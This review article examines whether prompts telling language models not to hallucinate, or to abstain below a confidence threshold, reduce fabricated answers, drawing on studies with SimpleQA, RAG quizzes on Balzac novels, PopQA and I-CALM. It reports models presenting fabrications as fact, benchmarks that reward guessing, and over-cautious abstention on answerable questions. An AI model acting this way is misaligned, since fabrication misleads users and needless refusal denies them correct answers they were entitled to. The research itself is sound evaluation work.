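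*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user much and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing a fabrication.

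These scores matter because developers use them to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers will be reluctant to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination if it also lowers the headline score. To illustrate this, they tested a simple technique on four leading models, again using SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

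| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The wrong-answer figures come from subtraction using the paper's published scores. For all four models, wrong answers fell by more than correct answers did, but every model would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

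Both versions of the paper propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The 2025 OpenAI version suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and telling it how many points each outcome earns. The *Nature* version mostly offers partial credit for abstaining instead, which leads to the same threshold. If the rule is hidden, a bold model scores best under one scoring system and a cautious model under another. If the rule is stated, a single model could in principle do best under all of them by adjusting its caution to each.

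Stating the rule helped in the experiment. When wrong answers cost 1 point, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the agreement check. The other two models improved by less. With the rule stated, the check no longer lowered any model's score, even when there was no penalty. (In that case the models used it to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.)

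All four models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, each model scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

### Objections to the proposal

Grading can only be part of the explanation, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In the paper's account, hallucinations begin earlier, during the main training on large amounts of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from this training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper uses grading to explain why so many of these errors remain after later training that is supposed to correct them.

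Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem will persist even if web search and larger models improve accuracy, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as those about a birthday nobody has published. A test that counts only correct answers will still reward guessing on those questions.

The right penalty also depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, but users seldom state a threshold for either. The authors accept that tests without a stated threshold are closer to ordinary use. They still defend stating one, even an arbitrary one, because it lets everyone agree on how to grade the answers and shows whether a model can adjust its caution.

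Many models barely change how often they answer when told that wrong answers will be penalised. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a range of models on maths and expert-level science questions, and the models answered almost everything even when the stated penalties made abstaining the better choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appeared only in the prompt.

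Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of being allowed to abstain. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

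Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. For example, a model might decline a question when the threshold was 50% but answer it when the threshold was 90%. Such inconsistencies affected 13.5% of questions on average and about 40% for the worst model.

At a threshold of 50%, the added line also made the models far too cautious. They answered about 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, or roughly 6 correct answers and 1 wrong one per 100 questions. Moon then applied the threshold outside the models, using their own estimates of whether each answer was true, corrected against questions with known answers. This gave about 33 correct answers and 13 wrong ones per 100, a much better result when each wrong answer loses 1 point. But the improvement depended on having suitable data for the correction. When Moon based the correction on one set of trivia questions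 and tested it on another, the external threshold sometimes did worse than declining every question.

Larger models may respond better, as the four in the *Nature* paper did. But if a model abstains more often after an instruction is added, that doesn't show that it is estimating its chance of being right. It may abstain more only because the instruction gives it that option.

### Why maximum caution isn't the default

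The 2025 preprint from OpenAI describes a system that would never hallucinate. It would answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do well-formed arithmetic with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so few people would find it useful.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the loss of correct answers a "utility tax" and argue that companies are often unwilling to accept it. They simulated a model that got 25% of its answers wrong but had well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

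Good calibration didn't prevent this because it doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its identical scores give no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. In the simulation, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 71% of the time. Yona and colleagues found that published methods for real models mostly score between 70% and 85% on this measure. At 85%, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 95% or above.

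The exact losses come from a simulation and will differ between real models. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could shrink them. Some think models already represent the truth internally and that better probes will extract it, but Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for rare facts.

Training a model to decline obscure questions also often makes it evasive about well-known facts or less helpful with tasks such as coding, according to Yona and colleagues. And a general-purpose chatbot has a single default level of caution for users with different needs. Someone looking for ideas to check may want every plausible guess, while someone checking a drug dose may prefer no answer to a doubtful one. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much worse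 a wrong answer is. Without that, nobody can calculate how confident a model should be before it answers.

Yona and colleagues propose avoiding part of this trade-off by letting the model answer and say how sure it is. Suppose it has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is right about 60 of them. Declining to answer would lose those 60 correct answers, while offering all 100 as guesses would keep them and let the user know to check. Such guesses aren't hallucinations in the sense used here, because the model doesn't present them as fact. But the warning has to vary with the model's actual confidence, because if the model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check. Users also get no warning about errors the model is sure of.

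### Comparing models at the same answer rate

Developers can train a model to be more cautious, but adjusting its caution afterwards is difficult. In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to abstain with a simpler setup, in which the model always answers and a separate program withholds answers below a chosen confidence. Changing that threshold can produce any answer rate, which traces the whole risk-coverage curve. A model trained to abstain usually has only one answer rate, so it appears as a single point on the same graph.

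They tried to move that point by retraining. One method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and sets a separate reward for abstaining. They trained each of three models on each of three sets of factual questions, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. They didn't test whether a prompt could change the rate, but they cite earlier work that found this difficult. *Honesty over Accuracy* also suggests that the rate is hard to adjust, since models trained for one fixed penalty currently outperform a single model trained to adjust to several.

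Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, trained with an abstention reward of 0, with the original models plus a separate program that withheld answers when repeated attempts disagreed in meaning. To make the comparison fair, they set the program so that both systems answered exactly the same number of questions. The average error rate was 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for the original models with the program.

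Most of that advantage came from better answers. When the researchers trained the models only to answer accurately and used a program that reads their hidden states to decide when to abstain, the average error rate was 26.0%. About 84% of the questions TruthRL declined, and about 85% of those the program declined, were ones the original model would have got wrong, so the two approaches chose what to withhold almost equally well. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks.

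The same kind of comparison can test whether an anti-hallucination instruction does more than make a model cautious. To test the "I abstain" line, Moon had the models answer every question and then, in a separate chat, judge whether each answer was true. Moon kept only the highest-rated answers, as many as the models had given under the instruction, and compared the accuracy of the two sets. The highest-rated answers were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, which could be chance. The instruction had moved the models a long way along the curve, but there was no sign that it helped them select answers any better than their own ratings did.

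## Does the instruction work when the answer should come from a supplied text?

Instead of relying on a model's memory, many products put a document in the prompt, or search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An anti-hallucination instruction should be easier to follow here, because a model can check whether a person's birthday appears in the text, but has only indirect signs of whether it can recall the date correctly from memory. The instruction should also lead to fewer lost correct answers, because a model that reads the text well has no reason to decline when the answer is there.

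### A quiz on Balzac's novels

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, whose two prompts appeared earlier, tested the instruction with stories based on 38 of Balzac's novels. The novels total about 2 million tokens, so the researchers summarized segments to get stories of the lengths they needed. They then inserted a paragraph of invented facts that fitted the story and gave the model a 30-question quiz to answer in one response.

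Extraction questions asked for a fact the story stated outright. Inference questions required a conclusion drawn from the inserted facts. The rest asked about things the story didn't contain, and the faithfulness score is the share of these questions for which the model did not invent an answer. A language model graded the answers against a key.

Each model took 100 quizzes with each prompt, covering ten story lengths and ten positions for the inserted paragraph. The longest stories filled the model's maximum input, which ranged from 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek to 1 million for Gemini. The table shows scores under the standard prompt, then with the anti-hallucination item added.

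| Model | Stories | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | All lengths | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Full length | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | All lengths | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Full length | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All lengths | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
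| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Full length | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All lengths | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Full length | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction clearly worked on GPT-5-mini, reducing the share of unanswerable questions for which it invented answers from about 26% to about 10%. DeepSeek also fabricated less, with almost no loss of correct answers. Gemini and Claude Haiku barely changed, although both had room to improve, having invented answers to 13% and 17% of these questions without the instruction.

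GPT-5-mini didn't improve just by declining more questions. If it had declined questions at random, it would have had to decline about 61% of them to reduce fabrications as much, and its extraction score would have fallen by about 58 percentage points instead of 6. Even on the longest stories, where its score fell by 17 points, declining at random would have lowered it by about 56.

The two prompts differ in several ways, so some of the improvement may have come from the permission to decline rather than from "Don't make it up".

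### Is there a "safety tax"?

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax". In their ICML 2026 abstract, they write that anti-hallucination prompts make models refuse to give facts that are present in the supplied text, "sharply reducing accuracy". The preprint's abstract limits this claim to "some models". In the main test, only one of the four models had a large loss of accuracy.

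GPT-5-mini's new failures also appeared mostly when the story filled more than about 60% of the model's maximum input and the facts were in the middle or later. The researchers suggest that the model becomes less certain of what it has read when the text is very long, so its confidence more often falls below the level the instruction sets. This fits the threshold model described earlier, but the researchers didn't measure GPT-5-mini's confidence.

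The full-length result is also less certain than it would be with 100 independent questions of each kind, because the questions came from only ten quizzes per prompt. If GPT-5-mini failed to find the inserted paragraph, it could miss every extraction and inference question in that quiz, so two such failures would be enough to produce a 17-point drop.

A second test scattered ten facts through stories of the maximum length. The researchers used nine statistical distributions to place them, some of which spread the facts evenly while others concentrated them in the middle or towards one end. Each model took one quiz per distribution with each prompt. Averaging the scores in the paper's appendix gives:

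| Model | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 49% | 74% → 54% | 70% → 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% → 89% | 79% → 76% | 96% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% → 81% | 88% → 89% | 94% → 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% → 31% | 18% → 12% | 83% → 93% |

These results are less favourable to the instruction. DeepSeek lost almost nothing in the main test, but here its extraction score fell 9 points while its faithfulness score rose 3. However, each prompt was tested on only nine quizzes, and about two thirds of Claude Haiku's improvement in faithfulness came from one of them, in which its score rose from 30% to 90%.

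The appendix also contradicts parts of the paper's text. According to the text, GPT-5-mini's extraction and inference scores fell to zero under the anti-hallucination prompt for two distributions that concentrate facts in the middle, the normal and the Lorentzian. But in the appendix, both Lorentzian scores were already zero with the standard prompt. The normal scores did fall from 60% to zero, as did those for a third distribution, the reversed Rayleigh. Faithfulness was 100% in all these quizzes with zero scores, the same score a model would get by replying "Not mentioned" to everything.

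Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that GPT-5-mini's safety filters may mistake a dense cluster of facts for noise. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their main test, in which all the facts were in one paragraph and GPT-5-mini usually found them. They also write that Claude Haiku became more faithful with the instruction, but its overall faithfulness in the main test fell from 83.2% to 82.4%.

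### How many questions must be unanswerable?

Whether GPT-5-mini's trade is worth making depends on how often users ask questions that the text can't answer. Let $u$ be the share of such questions, $G$ the drop in fabrications on them, and $L$ the drop in correct answers on the other questions. If a fabrication does $c$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the instruction pays when

$$u\,c\,G > (1-u)\,L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad u > \frac{L}{L + cG}.$$

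For GPT-5-mini across all story lengths, $G$ is 15.7 points and $L$, taken from the extraction scores, is 6.1 points. With equal weights ($c = 1$), the break-even share of unanswerable questions is 6.1 / (15.7 + 6.1), or about 28%. In the longest stories, $G$ and $L$ are both 17 points, so half the questions would have to be unanswerable for the instruction to break even.

| Model and test | Fabrications avoided | Correct answers lost | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, fabrication three times as costly |
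|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, all lengths | 15.7 points | 6.1 points | 28% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini, full length | 17 points | 17 points | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini, scattered facts | 21.1 points | 23.3 points | 53% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all lengths | 4.5 points | 0.7 points | 13% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, scattered facts | 3.3 points | 8.9 points | 73% | 47% |

Suppose a company's help desk uses GPT-5-mini with a manual that answers nine out of ten questions. At the rates for all lengths, the instruction would prevent about 16 fabrications per 1,000 questions and lose about 55 correct answers. The instruction is worthwhile only if one fabrication does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as one correct answer does good.

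The result also depends on what people ask. If they mostly ask inference questions, GPT-5-mini's break-even share is about 19% across all story lengths and 54% for the longest stories.

These calculations may make the instruction look worse than it is, because the extraction score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. GPT-5-mini missed 3.6% of the extraction questions under the standard prompt. If all of those misses were wrong answers, and the instruction turned every one into an abstention, the net loss would be only 2.5 points and the break-even share about 14%.

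### Shorter texts and simpler rules

A model reading a few short passages is less likely to overlook the answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 items each, first with no guidance on declining and then with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Only ten items were answerable. In the other 40, the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, the text only covered a related topic, or the user demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

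Without the instruction, GPT-4o gave an answer it should have withheld on 30% of all items, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 38%. With the instruction, neither model did. The rate for the older GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 50% to 6%. But the instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten answerable items. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but with only ten items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

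The mix of items also favours caution. Abstaining was right for 40 of the 50 items, so a model that always abstained would have scored 80% on Hintsanen's accuracy measure.

Another test used 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. The instruction raised abstention from zero to 100% for the two GPT-4o models and to 62% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The test measures how well the models follow an instruction to rely on evidence, but not how often they would have been wrong.

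Hintsanen was mainly interested in a system that combines the instruction with an automatic check. The check blocks an answer if repeated attempts disagree, if rephrasing the question changes the answer, or if too few of the answer's words appear in the text. For both GPT-4o models, the combination scored the same on the 50 items as the instruction alone, but took about 22 model calls per question.

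Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, isolated the effect of a single rule more cleanly. The baseline prompt told three small open models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer only from the passages. The second prompt added that they should abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. Each model answered 1,000 questions with both prompts.

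When the passages lacked the answer, the models usually declined even without the added rule. The rule reduced the average share of these unanswerable questions that they answered from about 6% to 0.3%. Most of the reduction came from Phi-4-mini, which had been answering 27% of them in one of the two datasets.

When the passages did contain the answer, the share of questions the models answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers the models now withheld, 173 had been correct and 205 wrong. If giving a wrong answer is as bad as withholding a correct one, the rule was slightly worthwhile even on answerable questions.

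The models were not very selective about which of these answers they withheld. About 57% of their original answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 46% of the ones they withheld. That is only a little better than withholding answers at random. (Requiring an exact match also means that some of the "wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently.)

### When the model already knows the answer

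A stronger model may not need the text. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested several models with a tool that searched 21 million Wikipedia passages. They asked each of 557 questions once with the full collection and once after removing the passages that contained the answer. The tool always returned its best matches, so the models received irrelevant passages when the answer was missing.

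In one version of the test, the researchers added a system prompt telling the models to answer "unknown" if they had no supporting evidence. The table shows the prompt's effect, averaged over two sets of questions. The first three result columns are for questions with their passages missing, and the last is for the same questions with the passages available.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory | Right when passages were available |
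|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 21% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 26% | 56% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 14% | 41% → 35% | 32% → 28% | 52% → 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 36% | 50% → 47% | 12% → 8% | 49% → 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 42% | 62% → 53% | 5% → 4% | 34% → 33% |

When the passages were available, the loss of correct answers largely disappeared and accuracy hardly changed. Opus 5.5 improved significantly on questions that required combining facts, from 58.3% to 61.7%. The instruction also made it search more, from 3.3 searches per question to 5.2 on the versions with missing passages. A request for evidence can therefore make a model with a search tool search more, as well as make it more cautious.

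When the passages were missing, Opus 5.5 gave about four fewer correct answers for every wrong answer it avoided. A correct answer with no supporting passage is factual but unfaithful to the supplied text, so whether withholding it is a loss depends on what the developer wants. A legal research tool that must cite its sources should withhold the answer, but someone settling a bet would rather have it. Sonnet 5.5 made a better trade by either standard, avoiding about two wrong answers for each correct one it lost.

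Both models answered most of the questions for which they had no evidence, despite the instruction. The wrong-answer rates are upper limits, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong when they were worded differently. This doesn't affect the abstention figures.

Chandradevan and colleagues also changed the tool instead of the system prompt. When the passages were missing, the tool returned a message beginning "No reliable results were found for this query". Among Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, this raised average abstention from 24% to 84%, compared with 32% under the instruction. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message, abstaining 3% of the time, compared with 17% under the instruction.

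The 84% is a best case, because the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the collection and triggered the message only for those. Automatic methods for detecting failed searches missed many of them or also blocked useful results. The strictest method, which used another language model to judge the passages, blocked the results for about a third of the answerable questions when tested with Qwen3-8B.

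### When the text is wrong

Telling a model to use only the supplied text causes a different problem when the text contains an error, because the model may repeat it. Setiawan took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one. In one passage, Anne Archer replaced the singer Tami Lynn. When told to abstain if information was insufficient, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, down from 58.2% without that instruction. Of the answers they gave with the instruction, 63% repeated the planted error.

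Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures. But the prompt required the models to answer only from the passages, and the passage named Anne Archer, so repeating that name was the faithful answer. The rule requires the text to contain enough information, which it does, but doesn't require the model to check whether that information is true.

Setiawan also tried abstaining whenever the model's answer conflicted with the one it gave from memory. The share of misleading questions it answered fell to 13.3%. The share it answered when given good passages also fell, to 33.4%, because small models are often wrong when answering from memory.

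*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an error when a model corrects a false statement in the source text. For example, a student's essay might call Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a model asked to summarize it might write that he was Chinese and lived in the Spring and Autumn period. This is true, but a teacher who reads the summary will think the student got it right. Similar corrections could hide a mistake in a medical record or a witness statement.

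To measure this, the researchers changed names, places and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarize them. In one version, a program replaced each entity with a word that a language model represents similarly. GPT-4.1's summaries omitted 82% of the altered entities and silently restored the original for 5.9%, or about a third of those it mentioned in some form. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B silently restored about 6% of those it mentioned.

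GPT-4.1 silently corrected fewer of the altered entities when GPT-4o chose replacements of the same type and similar form. It corrected 2.5% of all the altered entities, or about 12% of those it mentioned. The program's replacements could be cruder because it reduced multi-word names to a single word, and some may have looked like errors.

Li and colleagues then told the models to "only use the context and knowledge in the given text", not their internal knowledge. With the program's replacements, this instruction roughly halved silent corrections for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's rate fell from over 5% to below 2.5%. The effect was similar with the other replacements.

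A model told only "do not hallucinate" might still correct a supplied text that gets Confucius's nationality wrong, so a developer who wants the model to keep the text's version has to say so. A developer who also wants errors caught has to add another instruction, such as telling the model to report what the text says and flag any doubts separately.

### Rules in a longer prompt

Companies often combine a rule about missing evidence with many other requirements. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks built from real business queries in areas such as law, medicine and finance. A typical prompt might require revenue by region in a table, "Data Unavailable" in place of any estimate, and citations of both sources if two reports conflict. When the retrieved documents included irrelevant ones, the best model met every requirement in only 27% of its responses.

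In 227 cases, the supplied documents lacked the information needed to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, correctly declining 42.7% of the time, while the worst model declined 6.6% of the time. Adding explicit rules for handling missing or conflicting evidence to the prompt made only two of the 13 models decline significantly more often, and Opus 4.5 declined slightly less often. But the rules made all 13 models significantly better at pointing out conflicts between documents.

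Miao and colleagues suggest that conflicts are easier to recognize than missing answers because the model can compare the two statements. To recognize that an answer is missing, a model must determine that none of the documents provides enough evidence and keep the documents' content separate from what it learned in training.

However, this is weak evidence that the rules fail. The prompts with and without the rules were about different questions, so other differences could have hidden an effect. The comparison also had only 157 cases with rules and 69 without, so it could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

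Using a newer model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, some of them about features added after the supplied documentation was written. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model admitted it lacked the answer.

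Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt from another benchmark that restricted answers to the supplied passages, and the models declined many answerable questions. Nearly all the models were more likely to respond that they lacked an answer when given five retrieved passages than when given none, but less likely with ten than with five.

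## Does it work when the model answers from memory, or is asked about something that does not exist?

A model answering from memory has no supplied text in which to check whether the answer is there. If someone asks where a minor novelist was born, there is a right answer, and the model should decline only if it doesn't know it. If someone asks about the symptoms of an invented disease, the model has to notice that something is wrong with the question. An instruction not to hallucinate might help in one case and not the other, so the two need separate tests.

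### Forcing a guess after "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues tested models answering from memory, mainly on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short questions generated from the public database Wikidata. Every question has an answer, but many are about people and works that few readers look up.

They use the two-stage test mentioned earlier, in which the model must give its best guess after every "I don't know". The guess shows whether the "I don't know" replaced an error or a correct answer.

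Error capture is the share of the model's wrong answers and guesses that it withheld. Correct-answer retention is the share of its right ones that it gave as answers. If $S$ is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it declines, and $C$ is 1 when its answer or guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{error capture} = P(S=0 \mid C=0), \qquad \text{retention} = P(S=1 \mid C=1).$$

Retention is recall measured against what the model itself could have got right. A model that declines every question has 100% error capture and no retention, so the paper adds the two measures and subtracts 1 to get a score called $J$. A perfect model scores 1. A model that declines questions at random scores zero, whatever its rate of declining. For example, if it declines 40% of questions, it captures 40% of its errors and retains 60% of its correct answers.

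The guess has to come in the same reply, so the request for it is already in the prompt when the model answers or declines. This may make "I don't know" more likely than in a real product, where declining usually ends the reply.

### What permission to decline did

The plainest prompt contained only the question and a required format. A second prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 1,000 PopQA questions, calculated from the paper's rates. It also covers I-CALM and a confidence cut-off, which kept only the answers the model had given the highest confidence ratings. The last two columns give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining.

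| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 | −64 | −1,098 |
| May say "I don't know" | 226 | 64 | 710 | 162 | 34 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 164 | −236 |
| Confidence cut-off | 382 | 182 | 436 | 200 | −164 |

Allowing GPT-5 mini to decline prevented about seven eighths of its wrong answers, but also half of its right ones. About 36% of the guesses it made after saying "I don't know" were correct, compared with 48% of all its answers and guesses under this prompt. It was therefore better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, but it still declined many that it could have answered correctly.

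Zong and colleagues describe this as excessive abstention. Whether it is excessive depends on the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 1 point, permission and I-CALM score almost the same. If it is 3 points, permission is the only method in the table that scores above zero.

The same prompt had very different effects on the other two models. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions. Per 1,000 questions, its wrong answers fell from 444 to 229 and its right ones from 555 to 475, so it avoided 2.7 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with 2 for GPT-5 mini. Llama-3-8B had been getting 305 right and 658 wrong, but with the prompt it answered almost no questions.

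### Confidence cut-offs against I-CALM

For the confidence cut-off, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer or guess from 0 to 1. They then kept the highest-rated ones, matching the number of answers I-CALM had given. As in Moon's test, using the same number of answers isolates how well each method chooses which answers to give.

| Model | Share answered | Wrong among answers, cut-off | Wrong among answers, I-CALM | $J$, cut-off | $J$, I-CALM |
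|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The cut-off did better for GPT-5 mini, and I-CALM did clearly better for Llama. For Gemini, the difference in error rates is within the margin of error. The paper reports that I-CALM improved $J$ by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative. $J$ fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so the average mostly reflects Llama, the weakest model.

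$J$ is also flawed because a prompt can raise it by leading the model to guess worse after declining, without improving any answer the user sees. With Gemini, I-CALM produced 479 right and 227 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and plain permission to decline produced 475 and 229. A user would hardly notice the difference, yet $J$ was 0.38 for I-CALM and 0.31 for permission. Most of that gap comes from the withheld guesses, of which about 93 were right under permission but only about 66 under I-CALM.

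### Which parts of I-CALM mattered

Zong and colleagues removed I-CALM's confidence request, payoffs and principles in turn and retested GPT-5 mini on PopQA. Per 1,000 questions:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 433 | 327 | 240 | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence request | 185 | 65 | 750 | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 401 | 288 | 311 | 0.38 |

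The payoffs and principles made the model more cautious, while the request for a confidence score made it answer more often. This may be because the score lets the model express doubt without declining, for example by giving an answer with 40% confidence. Without the request for a score, I-CALM led to about as many errors as plain permission to decline, but 41 fewer correct answers.

The payoffs changed the model's behaviour, but not in the way that would maximise its score. With 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and $g$ for "I don't know", answering gives the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above $(1+g)/2$. Raising $g$ from 0.2 to 0.8 moves that threshold from 60% to 90%, so the model should have answered far fewer questions. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 59% of them at 0.2 and 60% at 0.8. Giving any reward at all for "I don't know" did have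 an effect. In a version without the principles, a reward of 0.4 cut the share answered from 85% to 69%. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left the error rate among answers at about 42%.

Under the scoring rules in its own prompt, I-CALM did worse than never answering would have. Replying "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions would score 400 points. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini scored about 338, Gemini about 369 and Llama about 208. GPT-5 mini would have scored about 446 with the plain permission prompt, which didn't mention points.

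### The nearest thing to "do not hallucinate"

The first of I-CALM's principles is "Always tell the truth. Do not lie or deceive." Like Apple's two sentences, it requires truthful output without specifying when to decline. Zong and colleagues tested each principle separately with GPT-5 mini, keeping the payoffs, the confidence request and the permission to decline. The counts below, again per 1,000 questions, are calculated from the paper's error rates and total scores.

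| Principles in the prompt | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 401 | 288 |
| Tell the truth | 364 | 222 |
| Treat all topics with respect and humility | 369 | 225 |
| Make no assumptions without evidence | 359 | 206 |
| All five | 364 | 200 |

A short request for truth can therefore reduce fabrication, at least when the prompt already gives the model a way to decline. It removed 66 errors and 37 correct answers. But a line about respect and humility, which mentions neither truth nor evidence, worked almost exactly as well. The researchers argue that the principles have distinct effects and that the gains don't come just from adding more instructions. However, they didn't test an irrelevant sentence for comparison, so they can't rule out that any solemn-sounding addition makes the model more careful.

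The extra caution caught more errors on rare facts, but it also lost a larger share of the answers the model could have got right. The researchers compared the third of PopQA questions whose answers had the most-viewed Wikipedia pages with the third whose answers had the least-viewed. Adding the five principles to a prompt that already stated the payoffs raised GPT-5 mini's error capture on the common facts by 13 percentage points and lowered retention by 9. On the rare facts, error capture rose by 17 points and retention fell by 13. The model makes most of its errors on rare facts, so there were more errors to catch.

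### When the model knows very little

SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, is much harder than PopQA. The table gives right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Question only | May say "I don't know" | Confidence cut-off | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 127 right, 873 wrong | 28 right, 129 wrong | 113 right, 623 wrong | 95 right, 641 wrong |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 274 right, 726 wrong | 201 right, 417 wrong | 244 right, 582 wrong | 249 right, 577 wrong |
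| Llama-3-8B | 55 right, 941 wrong | none answered | 32 right, 444 wrong | 44 right, 432 wrong |

Permission to withhold answers removed 744 of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but it also removed 99 of the 127 right ones, leaving 28, and 82% of the remaining answers were still wrong. Withholding the same number at random would have left about 20 right and 137 wrong, so the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. I-CALM's figures for GPT-5 mini are almost identical to what random withholding would give at the same answer rate, and the confidence cut-off did better.

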